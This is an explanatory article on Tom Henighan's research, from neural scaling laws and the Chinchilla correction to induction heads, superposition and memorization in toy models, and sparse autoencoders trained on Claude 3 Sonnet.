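# Tom Henighan's research from scaling laws to mechanistic interpretability

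## Henighan's background and the scaling laws measured at OpenAI

Tom Henighan is a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behavior by working out the computations inside it. He previously worked at OpenAI, where he helped measure scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of data it is trained on or the computing power used to train it.

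Henighan trained as a physicist. His personal homepage, *Tom Henighan*, lists a degree in engineering physics from Ohio State, a Fulbright year of biophysics in Delft, and a Stanford doctorate, finished in 2016, for which he used an X-ray laser to measure the vibrations of atoms in solids. He then worked as a machine-learning engineer at Beehive AI. A third-party career profile, The Org's *Tom Henighan*, lists him on OpenAI's safety team from July 2019 to January 2021 and at Anthropic from then on. He was one of Anthropic's first employees and helped build the infrastructure the company uses to train and evaluate its models. He appears to still be an interpretability researcher there. He co-wrote an interpretability paper with Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), published in March of that year, and a directory entry from April 2026, LLMpeople's *Tom Henighan*, still gives that as his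 role.

### Loss, parameters and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, while one that always gives it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3 nats.

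Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and a model's size, $N$, is its number of parameters. Compute, $C$, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, $C \approx 6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. The model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to process a token, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations. With fixed compute, a model twice as large therefore gets half as many tokens.

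Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They differ for every input, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for one concept. Henighan's later work is about activations and features. The scaling laws involve neither and describe the whole network's performance with one measurement, the loss.

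### The language measurements of January 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they gave a model ample data and trained it close to the point where it stopped improving, its loss followed a simple power law in size:

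$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. At 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.3 nats, which matches the one-in-ten model described above. Similar laws held for the amount of data and compute. The network's shape had little effect by comparison. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 at a fixed parameter count, the loss changed only slightly.

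The paper's contribution statement credits Henighan with the LSTM experiments. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. His LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens, where good prediction depends on a long stretch of earlier text. Changing a transformer's proportions, by contrast, mostly made little difference to its performance.

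The result with the largest practical consequences was Kaplan and colleagues' finding that, for a compute budget $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$, while the amount of training data grows only as $C^{0.27}$. Large models learned more from each token, so the way to reach a given loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop well before it had finished improving.

### Images, video and mathematics

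In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (October 2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues tested whether scaling laws were specific to language by training transformers on four other kinds of data. They used about 100 million web images, shrunk to as little as 8×8 pixels; 16-frame videos; images paired with captions; and computer-generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus and similar subjects. They turned each kind of data into sequences of tokens and trained the models to predict the next token. For an ordinary image, a token is one color value of one pixel.

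Henighan shares first authorship with Jared Kaplan and Mor Katz. According to the contribution statement, he ran and analyzed the image and video experiments and maintained the team's code for experiments and data analysis. Kaplan ran the math experiments, led the overall analysis and wrote the paper. Katz ran the experiments on captioned images, and Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research.

One formula fitted all the domains:

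$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is model size, compute or data, and $L_\infty$, $x_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted separately for each domain. The new ingredient compared with the language paper is $L_\infty$, the irreducible loss. The remaining term is the reducible loss, which shrinks toward zero as $x$ grows. The fits for model size, with the exponent for the best model size at a given compute budget, look like this:

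| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent α for model size | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | none fitted | 0.070 | $C^{0.73}$ |
| Images, 8×8 | 3.12 | 0.24 | $C^{0.64}$ |
| Images, 32×32 | 2.20 | 0.13 | $C^{0.65}$ |
| Video | 1.01 | 0.24 | $C^{0.71}$ |
| Mathematics (harder test problems) | 0.28 | 0.16 | $C^{0.69}$ |

Henighan and colleagues gave the two terms a meaning from information theory. If $P$ is the true distribution of the data and $Q$ the model's, the cross-entropy loss splits exactly into

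$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{1}{Q(x)}\right] = S(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

$S(P)$ is the entropy of the data, the randomness that no predictor can remove. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, and it is zero only when the two agree. The proposal is that $L_\infty$ estimates the entropy and the power-law term estimates the divergence.

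Although the split is a theorem, matching it to the fitted curve assumes that a transformer with unlimited data, size and compute would model the data perfectly. Some evidence supports this assumption. Henighan and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss of 8×8 images from the trends in compute and data, and got 602 and 599 nats per image, respectively. For 16×16 images, they got 2,023 and 2,013. The results for mathematics fit the assumption less well. A math problem has one right answer, so the entropy should be zero, but the fitted trends in model size and compute had constants of 0.28 and 0.14 nats. The test problems were harder than the training problems, which may explain these constants.

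### A worked example

For 8×8 images the fit is $L(N) = 3.12 + (N/80)^{-0.24}$. For a model with a billion parameters, the second term is $(1.25\times10^{7})^{-0.24} \approx 0.020$ nats per token. Each image has 64 pixels with three color values each, or 192 tokens, so the model's loss is about 4 nats per image above the best possible value, out of a total of roughly 600.

Making the model ten times larger multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.24} \approx 0.58$, a cut of about 42%. The total loss falls only from 3.140 to 3.131, or 0.3%, so someone watching only the total would miss this improvement and conclude that scaling had stopped working.

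The exponent determines how quickly the reducible loss falls as models grow. For 32×32 images it is 0.13, so a tenfold larger model removes only 26% of the reducible loss, and the fit puts a billion-parameter model about 350 nats per image above the irreducible loss. Henighan and colleagues extrapolated the compute needed to get within 1 nat of that limit. They estimated about 1,900 petaflop-days for 8×8 images (a petaflop-day is a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second) and $2.7\times10^{26}$ petaflop-days for 32×32 images, which suggests that scaling these models will never get there in practice.

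### Does a lower loss buy anything?

A model that improves in the third decimal place may have learned nothing useful, because the last bits of an image could be camera noise.

Henighan and colleagues tested this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They took their 32×32 image models, averaged the final layer's activations over all the pixels, attached a small classifier and trained the whole network further to name the object in each picture. They also trained identical networks from scratch on the labels alone. The pretrained models' classification error fell as a power law in model size, and it kept falling above about 10 million parameters, where the generative loss was already close to its lower limit. The networks trained from scratch began to overfit, learning the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

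This shows that the flattening of the loss curve did not indicate how useful a larger model would be. The reason is less clear. Henighan and colleagues favored the explanation that much of an image's meaning lies in those last few bits. They also offered a more mundane explanation, that pretraining guards well against overfitting, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

Henighan and his colleagues used math problems to test extrapolation, training models on a range of difficulty levels and testing them on harder problems. Larger models did better on the harder problems, but only because they also did better on the training problems. Among models with equal training loss, size made almost no difference to performance on the harder problems. Kaplan and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they trained models on web text and tested them on books and Wikipedia. These results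 support using loss as a summary of a model, and are evidence against the idea that size itself brings a separate ability to generalize. But they are averages over many problems, so they don't show when a model will acquire a particular skill.

The team also measured how much information a picture gave the model about its caption by comparing the loss on the caption with and without the picture. The difference was about 8 nats. Since the model's loss was about 3.4 nats per word, a 32×32 picture provided as much information as two or three words.

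Henighan also co-authored *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) with Danny Hernandez, Kaplan and McCandlish. The team studied how much pretraining on one dataset helps when a model then trains on another. They expressed that help as an equivalent amount of data from the second dataset, the "effective data transferred". Henighan says this quantity follows predictable trends.

### The correction of 2022

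The paper's big surprise, shown in the last column of the table above, was that the best model size grew as roughly $C^{0.7}$ in every domain. Ten times the compute would then call for about 5 times the parameters and only twice the data. Model builders acted on this. GPT-3, to which Henighan also contributed, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

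Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, got a different answer. They trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best size in three ways. The first two methods read it off the measured losses, by tracking the lowest loss reached at each budget and by fixing a budget and varying the size. The third fitted a formula:

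$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is a constant interpreted as the entropy of text, as in the 2020 work. Minimizing this loss with $C = 6ND$ held fixed gives an optimal model size that grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, parameters and data should grow at the same rate. The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data.

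Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new law by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as an existing model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, against Gopher's 60.0%. This is one comparison of two large models, but the result matched the new law's prediction and contradicted the old law's.

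Henighan and colleagues had noticed that their compute trend, extended far enough, predicted a lower loss than their data trend allowed for the few tokens involved, so one of the trends had to break. They suggested that optimization would become more efficient at scale and that the best balance between model size and data might eventually shift. Rough arithmetic with the 2020 language exponents suggests a simpler explanation, that they assumed data would grow too slowly with compute. If data grows as $C^{0.27}$, the loss floor set by the data falls as about $C^{-0.026}$, much more slowly than the compute trend's $C^{-0.050}$. If data grows as $C^{0.5}$, the floor falls as $C^{-0.048}$, which removes most of the conflict.

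### Where the 0.7 came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters, and it normally rises during a short warmup and then decays. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so measurements taken early in a run came from a model whose learning rate had hardly begun to decay. These results looked worse than those of a short run that had completed its decay.

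The guess was reasonable and turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the old result and then removed its suspected flaws step by step, over more than 900 training runs. Their estimates of the exponent on two text datasets were:

| Setup | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
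| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Add a matched learning-rate decay | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

(Kaplan and colleagues' own figure was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size, which gave the published 0.73.)

All of the important flaws affected small models most. Kaplan and colleagues left the last layer, which turns activations into token probabilities, out of their compute estimate. This understated compute by around 10% for the larger models in Porian and colleagues' set and by up to 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to train on more data than they needed just to complete it. Small models therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the need for data seemed to grow only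 slowly with scale. The batch size, the amount of text that goes into each update, was also too large for small models.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute more of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These parameters are a negligible share of a large model but can be most of a tiny one. Pearce and Song used the 2022 law to simulate models of the sizes used in 2020, excluded the embedding parameters, and recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Their own training runs used only five models, each with under 5 million parameters, so Porian and colleagues have better evidence on how much each cause contributed. Both teams confirm the exponent of about 0.5 and reject the learning-rate explanation.

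Neither team retrained image or video models. Embeddings should explain less there, since a pixel model has only 256 color values to choose from, compared with about 50,000 tokens for a language model. It is therefore less clear why Henighan's image and video experiments also gave about 0.7 than why the language experiments did.

The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the near-constant ratio to the near-equality of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both are 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires $B \approx 2.85A$. The ratio is empirical, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lowers it. Developers also deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the rule prescribes because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, small models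 are cheaper to run afterwards. Henighan and colleagues noted in a 2020 footnote that the cost of use would favor smaller models.

### Why power laws at all?

The 2020 paper ended with a call for a theory. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) now offers a serious candidate for the dependence on data. It predicts the exponent from two properties of the text.

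One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. The other is how much a longer context helps: the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous $n$ tokens, approaches its limit as $n^{-\gamma}$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.) In a sample of $P$ tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order $P^{-1/2}$. A correlation at distance $n$ stands out from the noise only if $n^{-\beta}$ is larger than that, so the longest usable context grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. Put that length into the formula for uncertainty, and the reducible loss falls as

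$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model use words from further back. The argument depends on the model quickly learning to use whatever context is within reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect shallow networks to do this.

For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, they measured $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which predicts an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agree, within the error bars, with the learning curves of the transformers they trained. The agreement is impressive because the theory has no constants to adjust, although measuring $\gamma$ requires training models on the text first. The tests cover only a few tens of tokens of context, while current models handle contexts thousands of times longer.

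The theory covers data and doesn't explain why larger models do better. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a 2026 synthesis of three papers, Yizhou Liu proposes an explanation based on the network's internal workings. In his account, extra layers help mostly by averaging out one another's errors. Extra width helps because a model has to represent many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. These features interfere with one another, and the part of the loss caused by this interference shrinks in inverse proportion to the width.

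## Explaining changes in model behavior: induction heads, superposition and memorization

Scaling laws are smooth, but individual loss curves have irregularities. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Anthropic looked for the mechanisms behind two of them. One is a small bump early in training, and the other is a range in which more data or a larger model worsens predictions on new examples. Henighan helped provide the models and computing for the early part and ran the experiments for the last part.

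### The bump in the loss curve

Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it came after "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the token marked with the current word, "cat", and makes that token, "sat", more likely to come next. The rule works for any pair of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. An ordinary one-layer transformer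 can't carry out this procedure because it needs two steps.

The team followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. At first the later token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap jumped to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there in models of every size except those with one layer. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a bump where it fell more steeply than before or after.

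The change also showed up in individual words. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at finishing a repeated "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This timing doesn't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. The models might, for example, learn at that moment to combine heads across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that a head could look up a token partly by the token before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. They also removed heads one at a time from small trained models. In models built only from attention layers, almost all the gain from context came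 from the induction heads.

The evidence gets weaker as models get closer to the ones people use. Normal transformers also have MLP layers, which process each token separately, and removing a head can disturb these layers in ways that are hard to interpret. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments and only about 15 snapshots of each training run. They found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that pass the random-token test and also help translate between English, French and German. Still, they call the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models correlational.

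The simple rule is incomplete even in tiny models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, replaced an induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a handwritten version of the rule. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference caused by removing the head, and extending the rule to also match on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later supported the link with the loss curve in a controlled experiment, where a small transformer's loss dropped suddenly just as induction heads formed. Cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output at the end of training reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so the correct predictions were coming from the heads in the second layer.

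Olsson and colleagues compared scaling laws to thermodynamics and interpretability to the study of single particles, and suggested that the bump could connect the two. They also proposed that one-layer transformers had not followed the 2020 scaling laws because these models lack induction heads, but didn't test this. Catherine Olsson did most of the research, mentored by Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability team. The contribution statement credits Henighan as a core contributor to the training infrastructure and as one of two people who managed the computing cluster.

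### What repeated text does to a model

Training sets often contain duplicates. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) used scaling laws and mechanistic interpretability to study how much harm these duplicates do. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small subset that the model saw repeatedly, so a smaller subset meant more repetitions.

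The team used the scaling law for clean data to calculate a damaged model's effective size, which is the size of a model trained on clean data that would have the same loss. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of its data 100 times performed about as well as a model half its size. Repeating a larger subset a few times, or a tiny subset very many times, did little harm. When the team raised the repeated share to 90%, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern called double descent.

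Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats, and a model half that size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorize the repeated tenth of the data perfectly. Its average training loss is then

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

This is slightly better than 2.0, so training favors memorization even though the model gets worse at new text. Memorizing a tiny subset takes little capacity, and the model can't memorize a large subset that it sees only a few times. The explanation fits the pattern, but the team did not measure how much capacity memorization used.

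They then tested copying, the skill that induction heads provide, by having models predict a *Harry Potter* paragraph repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful frequency, effective model size fell by up to a factor of 3 on this test, but by at most 1.15 on ordinary text. The score for how well heads find the earlier match fell as much as it would if the model were about 1.5 times smaller. In two-layer models, the effect was visible in single words. The model trained on clean data gave the "ley" in "unDursleyish" a probability of 68%, while the one trained on repeated data gave it 0.4%.

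These results suggest, but don't establish, that memorized text displaces induction heads. The heads degraded more than general performance only when repeated text made up a small share of the training data, and an attempt to trace the damage inside two-layer models was inconclusive. The team also left out regularization, the standard methods for discouraging memorization. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) examined models trained on their whole dataset several times. The penalty for repetition grew faster than the number of repetitions, and it was steeper for larger models and smaller datasets.

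Danny Hernandez led the 2022 project and did most of the experiments. Henighan helped train the underlying models, build the dataset and manage the cluster.

### Five features in two dimensions

Both studies concern attention heads, whose behavior researchers can test directly. Individual neurons are harder to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022), which lists Henighan among its 16 authors, showed how this can arise through superposition, in which features share dimensions because their directions overlap.

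Their toy network compresses a list of $n$ feature values, $x$, into $m$ numbers and then tries to restore the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$.

When five features are usually active, a network with two dimensions represents only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When the features are rarely active, it represents all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

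The angles between the directions explain why this works. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, and the others are 144° apart. If all the directions have length 1 and only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the network's output before adding $b$ and applying ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbors and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a slightly negative $b$ removes the small positive ones.

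The scheme fails when two features that are not neighbors are active together. The readout for each is then only 0.19, while the readout for the inactive feature between them is 0.62. Such errors are tolerable only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because two features are then rarely active at once.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. For directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$, with $\hat v_i$ the unit vector along $v_i$, the dimensionality is

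$$D_i = \frac{\|v_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat v_i \cdot v_j)^2}$$

A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. In the pentagon the denominator is $1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2 = 2.5$, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension.

### Memorization in the toy network

The toy networks of 2022 received unlimited fresh data, so they had no chance to memorize. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same network on a fixed set of $T$ examples. Olah had predicted the effect. Henighan ran the experiments with help from Tristan Hume and Nelson Elhage, did the careful tuning needed to produce it, and drafted the paper.

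Each example had 10,000 features. A feature was absent with probability 0.999 and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1, so about ten were active at a time. The team scaled every example to length 1, which makes memorization easier, and trained the networks for 50,000 steps on the full dataset. Most had two hidden dimensions so that the team could plot what they had learned.

With few examples, the feature directions looked scattered, with no clear pattern. The hidden vectors of the training examples, however, sat at the corners of a regular polygon with $T$ corners, and the formula above gave each example a dimensionality of $2/T$. The network had stored whole training examples in superposition, much as networks in the earlier work stored single sparse features. It could do this because two random examples share an active feature only about 1% of the time.

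With many examples, five real features formed a pentagon and the network mostly did not represent the other 9,995. Between these two regimes, the geometry was disordered, and adding data raised the test loss before lowering it again, a pattern called double descent. When the team also varied the number of hidden dimensions, they found regions where a larger network did worse. Strong weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training, removed the rise in test loss.

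The effect is small in absolute terms. Because every example has length 1, a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1, and at the bump the loss reached only about 1.01. Storing five of the 10,000 features perfectly would lower the loss by only about 0.05%. The experiment still shows the network switching from storing examples to storing features.

### Replications and the ten-appearance rule

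Two outside researchers repeated the work, and Henighan and colleagues published their comments with the paper. Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, used a tenth as many features and made them less sparse. He found the same shapes, and he also found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, kept the original setup and saw the same three regimes at different dataset sizes:

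| | Original paper | Jermyn's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disordered regime begins | about 700 examples | about 100 examples |
| Pentagon of features appears | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
| Highest test loss | about 1.01 | about 5,000 |

Neither side could explain the differences. Henighan and colleagues suspected that some training setting differed, and cared more that the transition existed than where it occurred.

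Jermyn then asked what determines when a network starts learning features. One idea was that weight decay eventually makes it too costly to store so many examples. But when he changed the weight decay, the transition stayed in the same place. The other idea was that the network has to see a feature several times, in different combinations, before it can tell it apart from the rest. A feature that is present with probability $1-S$ appears about $T(1-S)$ times in $T$ examples. When Jermyn varied $S$, the transition stayed at about ten appearances per feature. In the paper's setup $1-S = 0.001$, so this means

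$$T \approx \frac{10}{0.001} = 10{,}000$$

The estimate falls between the two measured thresholds. Each feature had appeared about 5 times at the lower threshold and about 20 times at the higher one. The rule was less exact for networks with more hidden dimensions.

He also repeated single examples, which connects the toy network to the study of duplicated text. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, one that appeared five times replaced one of the five features in the pentagon. When he repeated more than five examples, the network stored five of them and no features. A little repetition displaced general knowledge in the toy network, as Hernandez and colleagues suspected it does in language models.

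Jermyn, Olah and Henighan revised part of this picture in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). The disordered middle regime had worried them because it didn't look like features in superposition. It turned out to be an artifact of training getting stuck, which happens easily in two dimensions. With better-chosen learning rates, memorizing gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples. Above roughly 1,000 examples, the network stored clusters of similar examples instead of individual ones.

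By 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. The ten-appearance rule therefore seems to describe when ordinary training happens to find the features, not when features become the better solution. The update presents its results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting.

Language models might behave differently from the toy network for several reasons. The toy features are independent and equally important, while real concepts vary in frequency and often occur together. The toy network trained on the same examples 50,000 times, while a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times. Real networks also have far more than two dimensions, so training should get stuck less often. Olah tried a version of the measure on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. A few training images scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones, and they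 tended to be odd-looking digits that the network may have memorized. The test is harder to apply to features because nobody knows in advance what a real network's features are.

### Deriving scaling laws from superposition

Other researchers have since used the toy network to explain scaling laws. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the network so that some features are more common than others, and adjusted the weight decay to control how much superposition occurs.

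With little superposition, a network of width $m$ stores roughly the $m$ most common features and leaves out the rest. Its loss is the total frequency of the omitted features. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the loss falls as $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$, so the scaling law depends entirely on the data.

With strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps. Geometry limits how small these can be. Among $\nu$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap is at least

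$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

which approaches $1/m$ when there are many more vectors than dimensions. The loss therefore falls as $1/m$, so doubling the width halves this part of it. In the toy network this held for many different frequency distributions, as long as they were not too skewed (for power laws, up to an $\alpha$ of about 1.5). Word frequencies in natural language have an $\alpha$ of about 1.

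Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output matrix, which turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. For the Chinchilla models, they combined the published exponent for parameters, 0.35, with the rate at which parameters grow with width, and got an exponent for width of 0.88 ± 0.06.

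Both numbers are close to the predicted 1, though about two standard errors below it. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so the fit can't separate the effects of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the two effects should be similar in size.

The measured overlaps are also weak evidence that overlaps cause the loss. Random unit vectors have an average squared overlap of $1/m$ too, so we would expect to find that value in real models either way. A more convincing test would vary the amount of superposition in a language model at fixed width and check whether the loss changes too. Liu and colleagues did this only in the toy network.

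Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extended the theory to depth and training time:

$$L(m,\ell,\tau) = L_0 + \frac{a}{m} + \frac{b}{\ell} + c\,\tau^{-1/3}$$

Here $L_0$ is the irreducible loss, $\ell$ is the number of layers, $\tau$ is training time adjusted for the learning rate, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted coefficients. They attribute the exponent of 1/3 to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. For models with the best ratio of width to depth, the formula implies that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022. The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla losses well, although the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms strictly. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) also links superposition to training time, using a simplified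 model in which one network learns from another.

Liu and Gore argue that the exponents are the same for all current language models, and that data and architecture mainly change the coefficients. They put the exponent for data at 1/3 for any text, provided the model sees each token once. This conflicts with the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which that exponent differs between simple stories and Wikipedia. Liu and Gore fitted much larger models than Cagnetta and colleagues did, but they did not compare models trained on texts chosen to have different statistics, which would show whether the exponent stays the same.

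## Using scaling laws to train sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers who built the toy networks chose the features themselves, so they knew them in advance. A language model's features are not known in advance, and examining individual neurons doesn't reveal them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition causes such mixtures, researchers have to recover the features from the activations. The usual approach is dictionary learning, which searches for a large set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each activation vector is roughly the sum of a few of them.

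In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Henighan and Olah compared ways to learn the dictionary. They leaned toward the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple network, although SAEs had proved more fragile than classical algorithms. Bricken and colleagues later explained that SAEs were appealing because finding the best sparse combination exactly is a very hard computational problem, and a strong algorithm might recover features that the model itself can't access. An SAE is about as powerful as one layer of the model, so the model can probably access whatever the SAE finds.

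Bricken and colleagues, including Henighan, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team examined one with 4,096 in detail. Its features were easier to interpret than the neurons, and some responded to specific things such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. But the team had found no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working, and they didn't know whether the method would work on a large model.

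Without such a measure, the team also didn't know how large a dictionary should be. They hoped that the reconstruction error would improve much more slowly once the dictionary reached the true number of features. They looked for this change in small networks that classify handwritten digits but didn't find it, as they reported in the January 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. By then they had moved on to models with billions of parameters, where some features responded to the same concept in many languages.

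Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Henighan led the dictionary learning project. According to the contribution statement, he also ran the scaling-law experiments with Jack Lindsey and Conerly, built the first prototype of the software that managed the computing jobs, and coordinated the section on safety-relevant features, which other team members found.

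### How a sparse autoencoder works

A transformer's layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers (a vector) that each layer reads and adds to. The team recorded these vectors halfway through Sonnet and rescaled them so that their average squared length equaled the number of dimensions.

The SAE's encoder takes one such vector, $x$, and computes an activation for every feature:

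$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction, $d_i$, by its activation and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants to minimize the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

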